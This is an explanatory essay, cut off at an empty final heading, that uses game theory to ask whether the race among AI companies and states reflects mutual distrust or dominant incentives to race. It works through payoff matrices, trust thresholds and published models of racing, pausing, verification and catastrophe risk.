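# Is the AI race driven by shared beliefs or by economic and military payoffs?

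## Two explanations of the AI race and the games that express them

The AI race is the competition to build more capable artificial intelligence before anyone else. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, compete for customers, researchers and capital, and the US and Chinese governments treat a lead in AI as a source of national power. Several of the companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly match humans at most tasks, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. Many of the people doing this work warn that rushing could end in disaster. When asked why they do not slow down, companies and governments tend to answer that their rivals would not.

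That answer can mean two different things. The speaker may be willing to slow down if the others do, but doubt that they will. This is the belief explanation, in which the race rests on expectations. Or the speaker may think that slowing down is a losing move whatever the others do, because the profits and security at stake are too large. This is the payoff explanation, and if it is right, the speaker would keep racing even with complete trust that the others would slow down.

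The same explanation may not fit every race. The war games behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) included races between companies, between companies backed by states, and between states. Two American firms might be ready to trust each other even when rival governments are not.

### The case for each explanation

In the belief explanation, a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff and gains little safety, since a dangerous system is just as dangerous when a competitor builds it. If all the companies slowed together, each would roughly keep its place and face a smaller chance of disaster, so each waits for another to move. Kim's September 2026 article, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, expresses this version in its title. It opens with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic before his stock options vested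 and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents the version for states, in which the United States and its rivals might race to build ASI. It starts from an assumption that supporters of racing share, that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack data centres and chip plants before the project succeeds. AI capabilities would also have to improve very quickly to produce such an advantage, which leaves little time to work out how to control them. Even a well-controlled ASI would put enough power in a few hands to threaten the winner's own political system. A state that expects this advantage should therefore expect these dangers too, and should prefer a world in which neither side builds ASI to one in which it wins the race.

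The payoff explanation for companies is simpler. A lead brings in revenue, which pays for computing power and staff for the next lead. The firm keeps the profits, while the harm from an accident would fall mostly on other people. A rival's pause is therefore a chance to pull ahead.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set out the payoff explanation for states before arguing against it. On this account, the United States falls behind if it stops while China continues, so racing is the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does, even when both sides accept that the result could be catastrophic. They cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that opposed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence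 with more than $53 billion of investment shortly after the call appeared.

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of catastrophe does not break this logic. The loss from a failed deployment falls on every player alike, so it cancels out, however large it is, when a player compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first. This is probably the most forceful version of the payoff explanation, and it depends on the premise that the rival will deploy, which is discussed below.

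### Four payoffs and three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, allows a more exact statement. In the simplest case there are two players, and each chooses between racing, which means developing as fast as possible, and restraint, which means holding to a slower and safer pace. Four letters stand for what a player can end up with:

- R, from mutual restraint
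- S, from restraint against a rival that races
- T, from racing against a rival that restrains
- P, from mutual racing

One of these is easy to leave out. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and he favoured building. He never considered that neither might build, which Jervis notes strongly biased the analysis. The argument "if we don't, they will" also leaves out that possibility and compares only P with S. P is higher than S in all three games below, so this comparison cannot distinguish them.

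In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt or the trust dilemma, R is greater than T and P is greater than S. In this matrix and the next two, each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| Assurance game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, a player does best by restraining if the rival restrains (a payoff of 4, against 3 for racing) and by racing if the rival races (2, against 0 for restraining). The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, in which neither player gains by changing only its own choice. Both players prefer mutual restraint. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but who will each run after a rabbit if they suspect that someone else is about to.

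Raising T from 3 to 5 produces the prisoner's dilemma, in which T is above R, R above P, and P above S.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now gives a higher payoff in both columns. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, and both players get 2 when they could have had 4. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a matrix like this to summarize what supporters of racing believe, then argues that they rank the outcomes wrongly.

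In deadlock, racing is dominant and the players also prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Lowering R from 4 to 1 while keeping T at 5 is enough to produce deadlock.

| Deadlock | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| Race | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a deadlock, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so neither loses an opportunity by racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a deadlock in each round of its game, where T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of ending with nothing. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping ruin, so mutual safety gives the higher expected score once the risk of ruin passes about 13%.

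Deadlock can also arise from confidence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that an actor that expects to win may rationally prefer the race to an agreement that limits or shares the gains. A player unsure of winning must also account for the possibility of losing, so its P is lower. One confident player is enough to rule out an agreement because, as Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, there is no joint gain to negotiate over if even one side prefers mutual racing. Oye also cites the advice of Harrison Wagner, another scholar of international relations, that anyone who observes conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why a common interest went unrealised. That seems a fair warning about AI, where actors can easily say in public that they want to slow down.

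If mutual racing is so dangerous that P falls below S, the game is chicken, in which a player does best to stop when it is sure that its rival will race. Anyone who says "we race because they race" is therefore not describing chicken.

### How much trust is enough

In the assurance game the right choice depends on how likely the rival is to restrain. Let p be a player's belief about the rival, that is, the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Restraint then has an expected payoff of pR + (1−p)S, and racing has an expected payoff of pT + (1−p)P. Restraint is better when

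p(R−T) > (1−p)(P−S).

The left side is the gain from restraining if the rival restrains, and the right side is the loss from restraining if it races, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p > (P−S) / ((R−T) + (P−S)).

With R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=0, the threshold is 2/(1+2), or 2/3. A player who gives the rival a 50% chance of restraint expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. At 80%, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains. Two players will therefore race if each thinks the other is only slightly more likely than not to restrain, even though both want mutual restraint.

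If T rises to 5, R−T becomes −1, so the left side of the first inequality is never positive, while the right side is never negative. No value of p satisfies the inequality. Even if the rival is certain to show restraint (p=1), racing yields 5 and restraint yields 4.

The threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their ranking, so a doubtful player in an assurance game has to know how much is at risk. Oye writes that only the order of a player's preferences counts in a game played once, which is true when a player has a dominant strategy but not in an assurance game. The illustrative payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* are R=10, T=2, P=1 and S=0 (the printed matrix fits the paper's description only if the column player's number comes first). They give a threshold of 1/9, so a state should hold back even if it thinks a rival is much more likely to race than not. The paper attributes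 such low thresholds to the wide gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing, but T matters too. Raising T from 2 to 9 leaves that gap at nine points and moves the threshold from 1/9 to 1/2.

The threshold also depends on S, and in the first matrix it falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when S rises from 0 to 1. Jervis describes a similar dispute over the American hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two camps disagreed about S, and could have done so even if they held identical views of Soviet intentions.

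### Three meanings of "belief"

People who say belief drives the AI race may mean any of three beliefs, and the formula treats each differently.

In the formula, p is a player's belief about its rival and is separate from the payoffs. If p is too low in an assurance game, the players miss an outcome that each would choose if it expected the other to do the same. This is a coordination failure in the strict sense.

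A player's belief about the stakes is an estimate of how large the prize and the danger are, and it affects the payoffs R, S, T and P. Suppose the prize alone is worth 8 to a player who races while the rival holds back, 5 to each player if both race, and 3 to a player who holds back while the rival races, since some of the benefits spread. Suppose also that if anyone races, there is some chance of a disaster that lowers everyone's payoff by 50, while mutual restraint is worth 4 and carries no such risk. A player who puts the chance at 6% subtracts 3 from every outcome in which anyone races and gets T=5, P=2 and S=0, which is the prisoner's dilemma above. A player who puts it at 10% subtracts 5 and gets T=3, P=0 and S=−2, which is an assurance game with a threshold of 2/3. The game changes when the player's estimate passes 8%, even if the rival's behavior and the players' trust in each other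 stay the same.

In both versions, a player facing a racing rival gets a payoff 2 higher by racing than by restraining itself (P−S = 2). The loss everyone suffers if hurried development ends in disaster cancels out of this difference, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. It does not cancel when the rival restrains itself, because the player's own restraint then removes the danger. So fear of disaster cannot make a player hold back against a rival it expects to race, but it can make mutual restraint stable once both players hold back.

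Much of the argument about the AI race is about the stakes. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the situation is not clearly an arms race, because going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". Roussel and colleagues treat the perceived cost of losing control of ASI as the variable that decides whether a moratorium serves a state's interest, since states act on what they perceive. If everyone overrated the prize, the race would be driven by shared beliefs in the everyday sense. It could still be a prisoner's dilemma as the players see it, in which case reassurance would not end it, but better evidence about the prize might. Oye gives a precedent from the SALT I arms talks, where American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction.

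The third belief is that someone will build the technology anyway, which changes what holding back achieves. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, with results it considers just as bad. Holding back doubles the danger, so the United States builds. Here the "someone" is the rival, and a believable Chinese promise not to build could bring the 20% below 10%.

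A promise between the two players doesn't help if the "someone" is a third party. Suppose that in the assurance game, mutual restraint carries a one-in-four chance that an outsider builds the system and leaves both players with 0. R then falls from 4 to 3, which equals T. If the chance is any higher and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is dominant even between players who trust each other completely. American companies that might agree on a pause among themselves but worry about Chinese companies are in this position. Jervis adds a version without an outsider, in which leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere partner may be gone in a few years.

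### What each diagnosis asks for

In an assurance game, each player needs reason to believe the other will cooperate. Jervis writes that when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, inspection can ease the problem. Splitting one large exchange into many small ones can also help, because each side sees what the other did last time and loses little if it was deceived. Such verification works without changing the payoffs, because neither side wants to race against a rival it can see holding back. It can be imperfect so long as it raises p above the threshold. A binding commitment instead makes racing unattractive even against a rival that races, but *The Manhattan Trap* sees no prospect of one between states when survival is at stake. Verification also has a drawback. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists whose work the paper draws on, argue that arms control is rare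 because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections would only confirm that the rival is restraining, which is when racing has the highest payoff, so the payoffs themselves have to change. A penalty worth 2 on anyone who races against a restrained rival would lower T from 5 to 3 and turn the second matrix back into the first, where trust matters again. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes two measures of this type: liability that raises the private cost of deploying an unsafe AGI, and prize-sharing that shrinks the reward for being first. Governments can enforce such measures on companies, but states mostly have no comparable authority above them.

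Repeated play is the other way to make restraint rational in a prisoner's dilemma. If each player holds back until the rival races and then races in every later round, racing first earns 5 now and 2 in each later round, while continued restraint earns 4 every round. Restraint is then at least as good as racing if a player values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. Jervis therefore treats the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma as similar to a stag hunt. But Oye adds a condition he calls "quite restrictive": one round must not change the payoffs of later rounds by much. Yearly military budgets roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack does not. Competition over successive AI models looks more like the budgets. A final race to build a system that settles the contest would look more like the attack, and players who expect one have less reason to hold back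 beforehand.

In deadlock, neither inspection nor repetition helps, because the players already have an outcome they prefer to mutual restraint. Only a change in the payoffs, or in the players' beliefs about the payoffs, would change their choices.

A government that mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game, and holds back to build confidence, ends up with S, the payoff for holding back while its rival races. A government that makes the opposite mistake will keep racing while it holds out for enforcement it does not need. It may also lead its rivals to race, as it expected them to. Jervis observes that in the stag hunt, a hunter who voices his suspicions gives the others a reason to leave their posts.

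## What formal models of the AI race find

Early formal work on the AI race focused on how much safety the racers would give up. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled competing teams that chose their own level of precaution. The chance of disaster depended on the teams' capabilities, their hostility to one another and how much they knew about each other's progress. Competitive pressure raised the danger, and so did knowing too much about a rival. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon object that this model leaves out why the teams invest in the race at all.

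Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when unsafe racing is a problem. They simulated 100 players who race in pairs for a large prize and tend to copy whoever is doing well. An unsafe player works faster but risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. When unsafe work is 50% faster and the prize is near enough to outweigh any income earned on the way, the outcome depends on the risk of a setback. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads, and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Above 78%, safe play spreads. Han and colleagues call the range from 33% to 78% the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads even though two safe players would do better.

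That zone contains two of the games from the previous section. Two safe players each expect half the prize. An unsafe player that meets a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time a safe pair would take, but keeps it only if it escapes the setback. Adjusted for the shorter time, its expected payoff is 1.5 × (1 − risk) prizes, which drops below half a prize once the risk passes 67%. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 33% and 67%. Between 67% and 78% it is an assurance game with a trust threshold above 50%. Players who learn by copying end up racing in both games, so their behavior alone does not show which one they are playing.

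### The danger to the racer

*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that the race is an assurance game, without estimating how likely any disaster is. It starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to ASI and argues that, under those assumptions, a state should not race if its rival holds back.

The argument assumes that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, capability must jump so fast that rivals cannot keep up with their own projects, and the system must be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. The argument also assumes that states act rationally, understand what ASI would mean, and care above all about survival, with no particular wish to expand. Scholars of international relations call this defensive realism.

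These premises give a nuclear-armed rival its reason to attack first. *The Manhattan Trap* considers three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not have noticed what ASI means, but then there would be no race to win. It might not know about the project, but secrecy seems unlikely given the construction, electricity and supply chains required. Or it might hold off because it expects to win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can steal the research keeps pace, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

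The other two dangers, loss of control and the concentration of power inside the winning state, also follow from the size of the advantage. A system that can overwhelm the armies of great powers would be about the worst thing to lose control of. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

The more a state would gain by winning the race, the higher the risk of disaster must be before restraint is the better choice. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 1, a successful race at 1 + w, and war, loss of control or political collapse at 0. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth (1 − q)(1 + w), where q is the chance of one of these disasters. Restraint is better if q is greater than w/(1 + w). A state that would gain 10% by winning should hold back if the chance of disaster is above about 9%,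 while a state that would gain 100% should hold back only if it is above 50%.

Defensive realism puts w close to zero, since a state that only wants to survive gains little by defeating a rival that isn't threatening it. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, and if it holds, the argument works even when the dangers are fairly small. It is also the easiest assumption to doubt, because military superiority may be worth having for its own sake. *The Manhattan Trap* itself quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

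Whether the game is an assurance game depends on what happens when the rival holds back, and in that case the dangers also shrink somewhat. A state racing alone has less reason to skimp on safety than one in a close race. Concentrated power would mostly hurt people other than the few who held it, and those few may be the ones who decide whether to race. The threat of attack seems the best of the three reasons, because a rival with no ASI project of its own would still have a motive to destroy someone else's.

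The argument seems persuasive to anyone who accepts both premises, but it applies to few others. A government that expects AI to improve gradually would expect neither a decisive advantage from winning nor most of the danger. It could still compete for a general technological lead. *The Manhattan Trap* treats this as a separate policy and described it in 2024 as the dominant view in American politics. The argument does not cover companies competing for customers.

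Fear of being attacked is a reason not to start a race in *The Manhattan Trap*, but the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable in Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root models a rivalry between the United States and China in which each can choose sabotage. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the game starts as a prisoner's dilemma with mutual sabotage as its equilibrium. Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each of them makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only in the last version, which adds cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control.

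### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon, like Root, work at RAND, an American research organisation. Their model leaves out war and bases the choice on only a prize and a shared danger.

Two countries choose once, at the same time, between restraint, which is a baseline pace, and racing, which is a faster pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A. The other receives a smaller amount, B, because it can still adopt the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one races, the restrained country has a smaller chance, x. If at least one country races, both incur a shared catastrophe cost c, even if the restrained country wins. Both countries know and agree on all these numbers.

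The expected payoffs are:

- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c

Let g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), the extra prize a country can expect from racing, before counting the danger. It is large if coming first is much better than coming second and racing greatly improves the chance of coming first. Then T − R = g − c and P − S = g. If g is greater than c, racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater than g, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

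They do not calculate a trust threshold, but it follows from their payoffs. With these differences, the formula from the previous section becomes g / ((c − g) + g), which simplifies to g/c.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, then g = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. These values are invented for illustration, and the table only applies RAND's formulas to them.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| R (both restrain) | 6 | 6 |
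| T (race against restraint) | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| P (both race) | 5 | 3 |
| S (restrain against a racer) | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| Trust threshold | None | About 0.53 |

The change from one game to the other is gradual. If c is 1.7, just over the border, a country should hold back only if it is at least 94% sure that its rival will too. A country that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or to hold back should hold back only if c is at least twice g. Abraham and colleagues describe mutual restraint in the coordination game as just as stable as mutual racing. That is true once both countries are holding back, but it is a poor guide to which outcome two nervous countries will reach.

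As in the previous section, the shared cost cancels out of P − S, so it never justifies holding back against a country that races. This follows from the assumption that one racer causes all the damage and a second adds none, which Abraham and colleagues list among the things future work could change. If the second racer added a further cost d, P − S would become g − d, and with g = 1.6 and d = 2 a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival. The same holds if g is negative, meaning that coming second is better than coming first, as it might be for a latecomer that can copy cheaply.

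The model comes out differently again when the countries choose repeatedly. In each round AGI arrives with some fixed probability, and if it doesn't, both countries earn an interim return from lesser AI. Let q be the chance that a round passes without AGI, M the interim return to each country when both hold back, and F the return to a country that races alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

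((1 − q)/q) × (g − c) < M − F.

With c = 3 and q = 0.9, this condition holds as long as racing alone earns no more than about 0.16 extra per round. An extra 0.2 makes racing the better reply to restraint, even though AGI is no less dangerous. Small commercial gains that arrive in nine rounds out of ten can outweigh a large danger that arrives once, so two countries could be in an assurance game over AGI and still be in a prisoner's dilemma over everything they sell before AGI arrives.

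Repetition can also help, through the threat described earlier to race forever once the other side has raced. Without interim returns, this threat sustains restraint if c is greater than (1 − q)g. The first column of the table is a prisoner's dilemma in a single round, but it meets this condition if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below 62.5%. A side that cheats gains only if AGI arrives before its rival responds.

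A "round" in this calculation is the time it takes to notice that the rival has sped up. If noticing takes years, AGI is much more likely to arrive first, and the threat deters less. The model also assumes that racing doesn't change the chance of AGI per round, so racing affects who builds AGI and how dangerously, but not when. This is a strange assumption for a model of speed, and Abraham and colleagues note that the chance might in reality grow as knowledge accumulates.

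Abraham and colleagues also assume that the two countries assess the stakes the same way. If one estimated c at 1 and the other at 3, the first would race regardless, and the second, knowing this, would race too.

### When one state can be far ahead

Roussel and colleagues change the model so that the danger depends on how careful the winner was, and one state may be ahead of the other. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. An uncontrolled ASI is worth −C to everyone, so C = 2 means that disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing the disaster, while a state that pauses has no chance of causing it.

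A fourth number, σ, measures uncertainty about whether a given level of capability is enough to succeed. When σ is small, the result depends heavily on which state is ahead and which is racing. If two states are equally capable and σ = 0.1, a racing state beats a pausing one about 82% of the time.

The pausing state still wins the other 18%, because "pausing" in this model means running a slower project with complete safety rather than stopping. If both states pause, one of them still builds ASI and collects the prize. Roussel and colleagues present the model as a defence of a moratorium, but in the formulas they compare a careful race with a hurried one.

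Pausing alone now does some good. If both states race, the chance of disaster is 15%, and if only one does, it is about 12%, because the careful state sometimes wins. A high enough C can therefore justify pausing against a racer, which was impossible in RAND's version. At parity, a state should pause against a pausing rival if C is above

W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b))/2 − 1,

and against a racing rival if C is above

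sW/(1 − s) × (e^b − 1)/2 − 1.

Here s is the racer's safety level, 0.85, and b = (1 − s)/σ is the boost it gets from cutting corners. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. When C is below 1.6, racing is the dominant strategy and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is above 8.9, pausing is dominant. Between the thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, and the trust threshold is about 79% when C is 2, 48% when it is 3 and 20% when it is 5.

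Roussel and colleagues name four strategic worlds. In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. Trust is an assurance game, in which each state's best move is to do what the other does. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it fears disaster and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Subversion occurs only when one state is ahead.

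The borders move a good deal when the inputs change, as these values from the formulas show. The leader's chance of winning assumes that both states choose the same pace.

| Case | Both race if C is below | Assurance game | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Same, with W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first, with σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
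| Same as the first, racing 5% dangerous | 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Same as the first, leader wins 73% | 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Same as the first, leader wins 88% | 1.4 | None (the laggard races alone from 1.4 to 3.6) | 3.6 |

The last two rows bear on the belief explanation. Trust matters most when the two states are level, and over a smaller range of C as one pulls ahead. Once the leader's chance reaches 88%, at least one state has a dominant strategy at every value of C, so there is always a single equilibrium, which more trust would not change. If C is below 1.4, the leader races only because the laggard does, but the laggard would race whatever the leader did.

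Whether real governments are above or below these borders is much harder to say. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. They have no estimate of C, but argue that governments' perception of it is rising, citing the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries and the new national AI safety institutes. This is evidence that more people are worried, but not that any government thinks disaster is more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, or would act on that belief. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Roussel and colleagues conclude only that competition still dominates but the conditions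 for a moratorium may be closer than people assume.

### Two firms that can watch each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and, like real companies, can change their pace at any time and respond to a competitor's releases. It examines when such firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, which determines how fast its capability grows. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed v between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk rises or stays the same as the leader moves further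 above the threshold. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed v.

Profit rises with a firm's own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a lower rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance equally.

The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would be as bad for a firm as the changing risk it runs by racing from the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

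- If the effective hazard is below (1 − v)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − v)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

A firm's capability grows faster by 1 − v when it races than when it paces. If both firms race, each gains α per unit of its own extra growth and loses β per unit of the other's, so each firm's net gain before the hazard is (1 − v)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than this gain, the game is a deadlock, in which both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, although the rest of the world may be worse off.

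A firm gives up more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. If the rival races regardless, its growth hurts the firm either way, so the firm sacrifices the full (1 − v)α. When the hazard is above this level, slowing down is better even against a rival that races. Between the two cutoffs, both firms are better off if both slow down, but neither gains by doing so alone, which is effectively an assurance game. This region has width (1 − v)β. If a rival's progress did not hurt a firm's profits, β would be 0, the region would disappear, and a firm's choice would not depend on its beliefs about the rival.

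Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, so that the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and they set the effective hazard at 0.9. One firm starts slightly ahead, on the safety threshold, and its rival always races. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it paces until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. By slowing down, it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. If the rival would instead pace after catching up, slowing down would lead to lasting safety and be worthwhile.

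The basic version of this model has no prisoner's dilemma. Each firm immediately sees what the other does and can punish it, so pacing is an equilibrium whenever both would be better off pacing. The firms can sustain it, for example, by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing, provided the hazard is never so high that carrying out the threat would be irrational.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because it reduces what the firms give up. With a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold, and α = 2 and β = 1 as before, only racing is possible when v is 0.5. When v is 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and both racing and pacing are possible. When v is 0.9, only pacing is possible. This result depends on the risk starting as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the risk instead grows gradually from zero, a racing equilibrium can survive even when safety work almost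 keeps up with the fastest development. Higher risk and more patient firms also favor pacing.

Firms may also find that an agreement they would have kept earlier is no longer worth keeping. Even under the pacing strategy, firms that are already too far above the safety threshold keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and leave them exposed to disaster in the meantime.

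The prisoner's dilemma returns when firms can hide their progress. Firms use new models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, during which a rival cannot see what a firm has built. A firm that cheats can race throughout the lag before its rival reacts, which gives it a lead of L(1 − v) that it keeps even if the rival races from then on. If the hazard is in the middle region and never rises above (1 − v)α, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than some maximum. With a longer lag, both firms would prefer that both pace, but each has an incentive to race.

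The maximum lag at which firms still pace together depends strongly on the hazard. With α = 2, β = 1, v = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, it is about 0.6, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09. A modest hazard therefore gives firms a reason to pace together, but only if they can hide very little from each other. Above the upper cutoff, firms pace together at any lag, because each would want to slow down whatever its rival was hiding.

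Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress. One way is to let outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, follow research inside the company. This would not change the prize or the danger, but it would shorten the time in which a firm could profit from cheating. It is probably the clearest example in this literature of changing the game by changing what rivals can see. However, the model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is, which real companies do not. The firms in the model also care only about their lost profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier for firms that cared about the harm to others.

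### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, which makes development faster and more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway.

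Wioletta Dziuda, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

In an invented example, several equal firms compete for a prize of 10. If they race, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which every firm loses 4, including any that dropped out. Otherwise, one firm wins the prize. With two firms, each expects 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5, so both gain from racing. With five firms, each expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. Each still races, because dropping out while the others continue would give it an expected −2. All five would prefer that nobody raced, which would give them 0. In the actual model, the danger also rises with the number of firms, which lowers their expected payoffs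 further.

In this example a firm would race even if all the others stopped, since its expected payoff would then be 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. That makes it a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting the others to stop would not lead a firm to stop. In the full model, firms choose how fast to go, and each may want to go less recklessly if the others do, even though none wants to stop. If one firm can credibly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should therefore slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, which could not happen in a two-choice prisoner's dilemma.

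The contrast between belief and payoffs seems to need qualifying, because payoffs may keep firms in the race while firms' expectations about each other determine how many corners they cut. A firm could truthfully say that it would slow down if its rivals did and still refuse to pause.

The model also suggests why executives may ask for regulation while spending billions on faster development. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, the school's dean, says that such calls need not be public-spirited, because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below a critical level, more resources also lower the risk of doom, because firms spend part of them on safety, but above that level they raise the risk. Limiting firms' resources, for example by capping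 computing power, could therefore make a market with few firms more dangerous. The model's results support either some combination of fewer competitors and more support for them, or a cautious public project that leads private firms to slow down.

Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines a similar puzzle about states. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that decision-makers will wait when outcomes are very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models their contest as a preemption game, in which each player chooses when to move and fears that the other will move first.

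### Where the numbers come from

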